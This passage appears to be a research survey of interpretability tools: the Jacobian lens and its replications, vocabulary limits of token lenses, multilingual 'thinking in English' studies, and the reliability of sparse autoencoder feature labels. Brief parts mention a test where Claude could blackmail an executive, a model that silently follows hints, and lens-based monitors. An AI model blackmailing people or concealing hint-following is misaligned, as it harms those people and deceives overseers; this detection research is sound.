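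A word can also appear in the readout when the model isn't using it for the task. On Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model had to continue the text or name a famous author in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when the model was continuing the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

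Gurnee and colleagues also report that the lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. They don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or whether the averaged slopes fail that far from the output. They also found a change at about that depth in a test that didn't use the lens. They fed the model a blend of two country names and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers the activation changed gradually too, but from about layer 38 it switched abruptly from one country's pattern to the other's. This is evidence of a real transition in the model, although the early layers could still contain concepts in a form that the lens can't read.

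Even in the middle layers, some of the top words make no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens. In the last few layers, the lens switches to showing the next token. The readout is also a flat list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any sign of how the model relates them. Each direction belongs to a single token, so a concept without a one-token name has no direction of its own.

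### Replications and false positives

The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. Using fewer prompts probably did not hurt the results much, because Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on 10 already beat both older lenses. The multilingual and typo tests replicated. The association scores were low, but the new dataset accepted only one correct word per prompt, and the reviewer counted the test as a success after looking through the examples. The verse and arithmetic tests did not replicate, possibly because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

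The two-step factual questions looked successful at first, but swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. One would expect the opposite if the model were using the intermediate step. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Claude passed the check meant to rule out this explanation, but Qwen did not.

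The reviewer nevertheless accepts the paper's main claims, and recommends the J-lens for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour rather than confirming them. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, because the averaged slopes are a crude approximation and people may misread the words.

A reader of the review tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting the behaviour on new examples, compared with 0.690 for a method based only on the words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control texts with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader took as chance level and as evidence against false positives. The test covered only one behaviour in one model, so it is limited evidence.

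The way a monitor uses the lens can create false positives too. *Anthropic's J-Lens* describes a monitor that checks only a list of violent words. If the monitor applies the softmax to that list alone, the probabilities of those words must add up to 100%, so even a question about the weather will seem to activate some of them.

*JLence*, a reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, found that the word attached to a direction can also be too narrow. Swapping "France" for "China" in Gemma-2-9b changed the model's answer for the capital from Paris to Beijing, as intended. But the same swap also changed its answer to a prompt about Germany from Berlin (probability 0.58) to Beijing (0.72). On this model, the "France" direction seems to stand for something more like "European country". The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't have this problem. Swapping Spanish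 for French didn't leave the continuation in Spanish on any of the models, so that result may hold only for larger models such as Claude.

### The GPT-2 test

A replication on GPT-2 went much worse. It compared how high the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 new prompts. On the small model, the J-lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. On the medium model, the J-lens ranked it higher at only one of 23 layers, by a single rank. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens kept it within the top 43 or so throughout.

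Barez and colleagues describe the J-lens's purpose as showing what the model is computing internally rather than what it will predict, and this measure does not test that. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar next-token comparison on Claude, and the J-lens came last there too, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this a strength. But the J-lens does not always come last. *JLence* found that at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens's top token matched the model's prediction 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens.

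A second measure on GPT-2 checked the probability a lens gave to the tokens in the next five positions. The J-lens again did worse, with probabilities thousands of times lower on the small model. This result is more serious because the J-lens is supposed to capture effects on later words, but on ordinary text a lens can do well on this measure just by favouring common words. Neither measure used prompts with a known unspoken step, where the J-lens did best on Claude. The GPT-2 results therefore don't contradict its main claim, but they give no reason to trust the lens on models that small.

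They may also reflect a badly estimated matrix. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text when fitting the lens improved its typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that a few directions in GPT-2 medium's averaged Jacobian are about ten times too strong and favour grammar and punctuation over content. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ improved next-token agreement at every layer. This mixes in the logit lens, which was already ahead, so some improvement was to be expected. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens alone scored 0.275, so the Jacobian contributed something there.

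According to the reviewer, fitting a J-lens to a new model is easy enough that a coding agent did it fairly well from the paper alone. The reviewer recommends testing the fitted lens on questions that have known intermediate steps and that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

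## What a fixed vocabulary hides or favours

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all translate internal states into tokens from the model's vocabulary. A lens can name a concept only if that vocabulary contains a token for it, no matter how well the lens corrects the coordinates.

Developers usually build the vocabulary with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds the joined pair as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In the sample "low low lower new", two rounds of merging turn "low" into a single token, because its letters occur together three times, while "new" stays in three pieces.

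Common words become single tokens, while rarer words stay in pieces that may mean nothing by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. "Hawaii" takes two tokens with a capital letter and four without.

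### Numbers in digits and words in fragments

When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports. This was possible because each of these numbers is a single token for Claude. Many other models use a separate token for each digit. If such a model did the same calculation, even a perfect lens could show only the digit that the model would write first:

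| Step | Value | Lens with whole-number tokens | Lens with digit tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 17 | 21 | 21 | 2 |
| × 2 | 42 | 42 | 4 |
| + 7 | 49 | 49 | 4 |

The last step can't be seen, because 42 and 49 both begin with 4. The digits 2 and 4 also occur in the question, so a reader could mistake the two intermediate results for copies of the input. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later tokens, so it might list "1" beside "2", but without their order, the number could be 12 or 21. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that a model which splits numbers this way probably still has a direction for twenty-two as a whole, but the lens has no word for that direction.

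Split words cause similar trouble. In one test, Claude played a company's email assistant and had the chance to blackmail an executive. The top entries of the Jacobian lens included "black" and "ext". A reader who knows the scenario will recognise the beginning of "blackmail", but someone who doesn't may take "black" for a colour. On a question that required the model to think of photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot". A phrase such as "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text that a model reads) shows up as two separate words, which the reader has to put together.

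### Evidence for whole words inside the model

These fragments would be an accurate readout if the model itself worked with fragments. Two studies of Llama models indicate that it mostly doesn't.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from an activation. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. The same happened at the last token of words split into several tokens in Wikipedia articles, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues think the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole. A linear probe would also fail if the model kept the pieces in another form, so the drop alone doesn't prove the information is gone.

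They then used this drop to list the words and phrases that the model treats as units. They recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 45% of these were split words or names. But they recovered less than 2% of the split words in those articles. Nobody has a list of the units the model really uses, so it is hard to say which of the other sequences are mistakes.

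In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the last piece of a word comes to stand for the whole. They split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They then compared the model's activation at the last piece with the embeddings of all tokens. By layer 15 of Llama-2-7B, the nearest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases, although that word's token was not in the input.

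A word that is always split into pieces has no embedding of its own to compare with. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the activation from the last piece into a new prompt, in place of a word the model had to repeat. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the correct word, piece by piece, in 64% of cases. The model could have been copying a stored list of pieces, but Feucht and colleagues' probe results on the same model make that less likely.

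The model failed to repeat 22.6% of the split words, whichever layer the activation came from. Kaplan and colleagues suggest it may have no unified representation of these words. The test could also have missed a representation for some of them, because it feeds an activation from a later layer into the model's input, where the coordinates may differ.

In a further experiment, the researchers added the whole-word vectors to the model's vocabulary, for both input and output, without retraining the model. It used the new entries successfully on Wikipedia text, and its predictions, if anything, improved slightly. This is good evidence that the vectors work as words for the model. It also shows that what a lens can name is limited partly by the list of rows it uses, which researchers can lengthen.

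### Lenses with longer vocabularies

Gurnee and colleagues extended the Jacobian lens in two ways. Their template lens has a vocabulary of about 12,700 common words, whatever their number of tokens. For each word w, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to w and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged its final activations to get μ_w. The direction for w is

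t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ),

where μ is the average over the passages for all words, Σ records how the entries of the activation vary together, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives less weight to entries that vary a lot anyway. Suppose that μ_w − μ is (2, 2), that the two entries vary independently with variances 4 and 1, and that λ is negligible. Then t_w is (0.5, 2), so the steadier entry counts four times as much.

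The template lens read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Swapping its Tchaikovsky direction with its Beethoven direction changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. Gurnee and colleagues also tested both lenses on 126 questions in which the unspoken intermediate step was a word of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token words but much worse on longer ones, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length.

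The lens also has weaknesses. Its vocabulary is different, but it is still a fixed list. The lens learns from passages in which the model is about to say the word, so it can pick up anything typical of such passages. Gurnee and colleagues found that it sometimes showed the final answer too early, much like the tuned lens. A few words also ranked highly on many unrelated texts, and the researchers removed these from the vocabulary. Even in the final layer, the word that the model went on to write was among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time.

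The oracle lens doesn't use a fixed vocabulary. It relies on two models, trained one after the other. The first turns a phrase into a template-like direction, and was frozen before the second was trained. The second, called the oracle, takes an activation and generates phrases whose directions add up approximately to that activation. On buggy code, the lens produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. A lens limited to single tokens would need several separate entries to describe it.

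On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the activation's variance after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle confabulates less than a natural language autoencoder because its partner is already frozen, so the two can't develop a shared code. But a language model still writes the phrases, and a phrase can improve the reconstruction even if some of its words are wrong.

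### English words in the middle of a French-to-Chinese translation

A vocabulary can also favour some readouts over others. The best-known possible example is the finding that multilingual models pass through English.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied three Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. They chose 139 concepts for which the Chinese and English words are both single tokens, so that they could read both probabilities directly from the logit lens. They avoided the tuned lens because it would have shown the final Chinese output at earlier layers.

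In the first half of the network, neither the English word "flower" nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability. Then "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English or faster than it.

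Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts rather than words of any language, and that these concepts lie closer to the English output vectors (the rows of the unembedding) than to the Chinese ones. This explanation is more cautious than concluding that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. They measured how much of each activation points towards the output vectors and found that this share stayed low until layer 70, so the lens could not show most of the activation before then.

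### Whether the lens supplies the English

The course notes from Northeastern give two rival explanations for why the logit lens displays English. The unembedding may turn almost any activation into English because the training text was mostly English, or the way the tokenizer splits words may create the pattern. According to the notes, the logit lens also cannot show whether the model uses the English that the lens displays.

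A toy model shows how the unembedding could do this. In it, the first entry of an activation measures how strongly it represents a flower, and the second represents the language, positive for Chinese and negative for English. The output vector for "flower" is (1.2, −1), and the one for the Chinese word 花 is (1, 1).

| Layer | Activation | "flower" | "花" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (5, 0) | 6 | 5 | flower (73%) |
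| Final | (5, 3) | 3 | 8 | 花 (99%) |

In a toy model, the middle layer represents the concept of a flower but no language. The lens returns an English word because the English vector responds slightly more strongly to that concept. Wendler and colleagues propose a similar account, in which the model has a real bias towards English in how concepts line up with words, but need not have chosen an English word at any point.

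The reviewer of the workspace paper worries that English tokens have longer output vectors because they are more common. A token's score is the length of the activation times the length of the token's output vector times the cosine of the angle between them, so tokens with longer vectors get more extreme scores and appear more often in lists of top tokens. In the largest Llama 2 model, a normalised activation has a length of about 90, and output vectors have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Suppose two output vectors both have a cosine of 0.1 with the activation, and one is longer by one standard deviation. The token with the longer vector then scores higher by 90 × 0.23 × 0.1, or about 2.1, which makes it about eight times as probable as the other token.

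Small differences in length could therefore produce a large preference for English. But the figure of 0.23 describes the whole vocabulary, and the effect depends on whether English words have longer vectors than their Chinese equivalents. Researchers could test this by scaling all output vectors to the same length and repeating the measurement.

Uneven splitting can't fully explain the main result, because Wendler and colleagues used single tokens for both languages. Splitting matters more for their other languages. Only 13% of their Russian words were single tokens, compared with 43% of the German words and 55% of the French. In the repetition task, English came first in all of these languages but not in Chinese. Wendler and colleagues take this as a sign that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens.

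The vocabulary also limits later studies. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the lens's probabilities for synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to avoid false matches. Languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces may be less likely to reach this threshold. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of reasoning in Japanese, could not separate Japanese from Chinese because the two share many characters, so it could only compare English tokens with all others. By that measure, Qwen-3 moved to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. This suggests that the pattern depends on the model, but each model also has its own unembedding, so the difference could lie in the activations or in the lens.

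### Evidence from interventions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude uses the English words that a lens displays. They asked it in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and in the middle layers the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English as well as the Chinese answer. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", Claude's answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

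This is good evidence that the directions with English labels carry meaning that the model uses, so the English readout is more than a by-product. It is weaker evidence that the model thinks in English. Suppose the direction for "big" is b + e, where b is the concept and e is whatever English words have in common, and the direction for "long" is l + e. The swap adds some multiple of

(l + e) − (b + e) = l − b

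to the activation, and the English part cancels. If the Chinese words have the directions b + z and l + z, swapping them adds a multiple of l − b as well. Only a difference between the two swaps would point to a special role for English. Real directions probably don't separate this neatly, though the reviewer also expects that words with the same meaning in two languages differ mostly by a direction for the language.

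Some components inside Claude fit this picture of shared concepts. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the concept of water together with signs of French text, and then promotes "eau". For the feature's input side, the Jacobian lens lists words for water in several languages. This evidence also comes from a lens, but here English words don't displace those from other languages.

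In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran experiments that don't depend on a lens. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied an activation from the good translation of a different sentence.

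In Gemma 3 4B, copying at layer 16 switched most outputs to English when the good run was a translation into English. It made no difference whether the copied activation came from the same sentence. From layer 17 on, only an activation from the same sentence improved the content. A multiple-choice reading test gave the same layer. Copying the matching activation raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while activations from other questions left it near chance. Two other models showed the same order:

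| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Other target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column comes from pairs of closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish. Copying rarely changed the language in these pairs, perhaps because the model also stores the target language at other positions in the prompt.

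Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models choose English by default before they settle the content, then replace it later if the task requires another language. They found a similar sequence of layers with the logit lens. The experiments show that the language and content of an output are partly separate inside the model. But the activations that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. This shows that a request for English can take effect early, but doesn't show that a translation from French to Chinese passes through English when nobody has asked for it.

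A preference for English also appears in text that models write for themselves. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examines agents that receive a task in another language, plan in English and then answer. At first, removing the English planning seemed to help all four models. But when the researchers compared reasoning of equal length, removing it made the three models that relied on it most behave less consistently across languages. So English planning is useful to these models, and researchers can detect it without a lens. However, written plans differ from activations, and a model could write its plan in English while its middle layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language.

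The shared-concept explanation accounts for more of these results than a hidden translation into English does. Qian and Scherrer also cite Dumas and colleagues (2025), who used the same copying method and found concepts represented independently of language. A more direct test would be to give the model a French-to-Chinese prompt and remove from the middle layers only what distinguishes English words from Chinese ones, leaving the concept in place. If the model translates by way of English, its Chinese answers should get worse.

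## Sparse autoencoder features and their written labels

A vocabulary lens starts with a list of words and looks for each one in the activation. A sparse autoencoder instead finds recurring directions in the activations without using any words, and a language model then writes a phrase for each direction. Because the phrase can be any length, it can describe things that have no token of their own. But the reader now depends on both the autoencoder and the language model, and each introduces its own errors.

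### From an activation to a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of learned directions:

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n + e

Here d₁ is the decoder direction of feature 1, z₁ is the strength of that feature in this activation, b is a constant, and e is the error term, whatever the sum misses. There are far more features than entries in the activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a model whose activations have 2,304 entries. But nearly all the strengths are zero in any one activation. This design follows from the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time.

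The first half of the network, the encoder, calculates the strengths:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

W and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖e‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n),

which is the squared length of the error plus a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used a simpler rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

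Suppose a toy autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and can use only one at a time. For the activation (2.6, 4.3), the best choice is the third feature with strength 5. This gives (3, 4) and leaves an error of (−0.4, 0.3). If the third feature is labeled "brass instruments", the readout is "brass instruments, strength 5".

This readout can be wrong in two ways, and fixing one does not fix the other. The error (−0.4, 0.3), which is the part of the activation missing from the readout, may contain something the model uses that no label describes. The label may also be wrong, for example if the feature is active for every instrument in a jazz band.

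### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

The usual check on the autoencoder is the splice test. Researchers run the target model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction (the sum without e), and run the later layers on that reconstruction. They then measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

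Researchers often compare the rise with the damage done by setting the whole activation to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_splice) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally, 12 when the activation is set to zero, and 2.2 when the activation is replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The score is (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2), or 98%. Setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations, scored 98.2%. They proposed a more informative measure, which is how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

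Researchers have disagreed about whether these errors do more harm than their size would suggest. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarises the dispute. Gurnee (2024) found that the reconstruction raised the loss more than a random change of the same size. Two follow-up studies found no such gap when the random change followed the difference between two real activations. A completely random change is probably too mild a comparison, because much of it lies in directions along which real activations hardly vary.

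Engels and colleagues then studied the error term on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the activation could predict about half of the variance in the error vector, although this ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The size of the error was even easier to predict. Large autoencoders did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Engels and colleagues conclude that there are whole regions of the activation space that the autoencoders largely fail to learn.

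The predictable part of the error shrank as the autoencoders got wider, so it probably includes features that a larger autoencoder would find. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed about the same size at a given level of sparsity, however many features the autoencoder had. Gao and colleagues had also found that their reconstruction errors seemed to level off above zero. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. So the autoencoder omits information that matters to the model's predictions, and adding more features may never recover some of it.

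The features an autoencoder does find may also be the wrong ones. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations with 100 entries by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200. Some directions were common and others rare. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0% and a perfect copy scores 100%. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. With thousands of directions available, an autoencoder can approximate an activation fairly well using a different combination from the one that produced it.

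### Writing a label and scoring it

Korznikov and colleagues describe a typical labelling procedure. For each feature, they collected up to 15 passages in which it was most active and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave a separate GPT-4o-mini model this description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and had it guess whether each passage did. The label's score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing gives 0.5.

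There are several ways to score a label. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 use a neuron's label to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token, then scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Another method, called fuzzing, needs less compute. It marks certain tokens in a passage and asks a language model whether those tokens activate the feature.

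All these scores depend on which texts the test includes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on random text than on a mix of random text and the texts that activate each feature most strongly. The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers, so the choice of texts affected the comparison between methods less than it affected the scores.

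### A different pattern in every collection

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading the strongest examples can be. They studied single entries (neurons) of the final activation in BERT, an early transformer, and looked up the sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the answer depended on where the sentences came from:

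| Collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Historical events, opening with a date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone who had used only the Quora questions would have had good reason to label the neuron "song meanings".

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random, so the patterns were real. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which has no special role in the model. Across the study's four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

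Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share something unrelated to the direction as a whole. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

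### Precision and recall

A label can fail by covering texts that do not activate the feature, or by leaving out texts that do. The first failure lowers the label's precision, which is the share of the texts it covers that activate the feature. The second lowers its recall, which is the share of activating texts that it covers.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured the precision and recall of labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels from the best 0.6%, all scoring at least 0.8 on Bills and colleagues' test. For each label, they generated sentences containing words it covers and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday"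 in one sentence, but did respond to something in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The original test missed these errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If a fraction p of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

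1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", this chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well although it is far too broad. They expect such errors to get worse as autoencoders grow, because the features become more specific. Checking recall alone would not catch these errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested scoring methods on neurons whose function was known in advance. On a scale where 1 means a method always ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, recall alone reached 0.67 and precision alone 0.80.

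Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's behaviour as their labels suggest. For a neuron with a label about years, they could have the model complete "The year after 2023 is" while replacing that neuron's value with one from a run on a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change. They found little or no such effect. The cause may be the neurons rather than the labels, since the model could spread a concept over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve that problem, but their features get labels in much the same way.

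### Running a model from its labels

If the labels captured everything about the features, a language model could replace the encoder. It would read the labels and judge from the text which features should be active and how strongly, and the decoder would turn its answers back into an activation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this on Gemma 2 9B, using an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. Replacing the encoder completely almost destroyed Gemma's performance.

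To find out why, the researchers split the task into three parts. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B had to recognise the active features from their labels. It found 42% of them when the labels came from examples of varying strength, and 34% when they came only from the strongest examples. A larger Llama model did little better. Showing the model each label's score helped most, raising the share to 58%.

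Second, it had to reject the inactive features, and it did so correctly 90% of the time. That sounds better, but almost all features are inactive:

| Inactive features correctly rejected | Features wrongly marked active | Features really active |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 13,000 | about 50 |
| 99.9% | about 130 | about 50 |
| 99.99% | about 13 | about 50 |

At 90% accuracy, only about one in 600 of the features that the labels predict to be active is active. The usual label score doesn't show this because it uses similar numbers of texts where the feature is active and where it is inactive. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, still measures interpretability with ten active and ten inactive texts per neuron.

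Third, the model had to estimate how strong each active feature was. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the true strengths, at 0.1 to 0.2. The labels therefore carry some information about when a feature is active, but almost none about how strongly.

Some of this loss may have come from Llama misapplying good labels. The researchers could recover a large part of the full autoencoder's predictive performance with fewer than half of the active features, provided they chose the strongest ones and kept their true strengths. Llama was also better at recognising strong features than weak ones. A person who reads only the labels of the few strongest features therefore faces an easier task than the one tested here.

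### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

A label can also be correct about a feature and still show nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by labelling the features of untrained models. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, either with the same models before training or with copies whose weights were replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the activations of each version, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features per autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

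On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. But the scores fell to about chance in a further control, where Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, even when the same token appeared again.

This control suggests why the random models did so well. A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations are similar each time the same token appears, so they preserve regularities in the text. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the token "papers" in such a network, and the label "papers" will predict very well when that feature is active.

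Some labels also made these features sound more sophisticated than they were. In one random model, the strongest examples of a feature all contained the token "Stark", in phrases such as "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". The language model that wrote the labels described this feature as "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

Bricken and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that label scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers well. Heap and colleagues agree that small random models scored lower than trained ones, but say the gap narrowed as models grew. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare and go with particular words, so the text itself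 supplies sparse features, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

The trained and random models also differed in a way that the label scores did not capture. In the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while in the random models they continued to respond to one or a few. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. So autoencoders may still find something in trained models, but a high average label score is too easy to get to count as evidence that they have.

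### Random parts in the autoencoder

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tried the reverse experiment, keeping the trained model and making parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This version's labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

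This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still learn a lot. It can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The "random" features could therefore move a long way towards real ones. Stricter versions did worse. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7, and the variance explained fell to 60%, from 85% for an ordinary autoencoder with the same kind of sparsity. Even so, a test that scores such different autoencoders at 0.88 and 0.90 is not very sensitive.

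*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the label score by a different method. The score is highly repeatable, with an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs on the same autoencoder. But it could not reliably distinguish differences between four similar autoencoders from the noise between training runs. It also can't be checked on artificial activations, where the true features are known, because those features have no meaning that words could describe.

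Learned features do better than random ones on some practical tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses features to match corresponding terms, for example between biomedical vocabularies. On a scale where 1 means the right match always comes first, learned features beat a random encoder of the same width and sparsity by 0.10 to 0.13 on the biomedical tasks. The random features did worse than the plain activations. This is good evidence that training gives the features useful content. It isn't evidence that the labels describe that content correctly, because the task doesn't use them.

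### Features that come back

Retraining the autoencoder is a better test for separating trained from random models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run's autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

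The share of stable features fell sharply when the test was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights. The label scores did not reveal this difference, since they could still be high for the random model. These high scores confirm Heap and colleagues' result on another model.

Stable features also mattered more to the trained model. Removing them from the reconstruction raised its prediction loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

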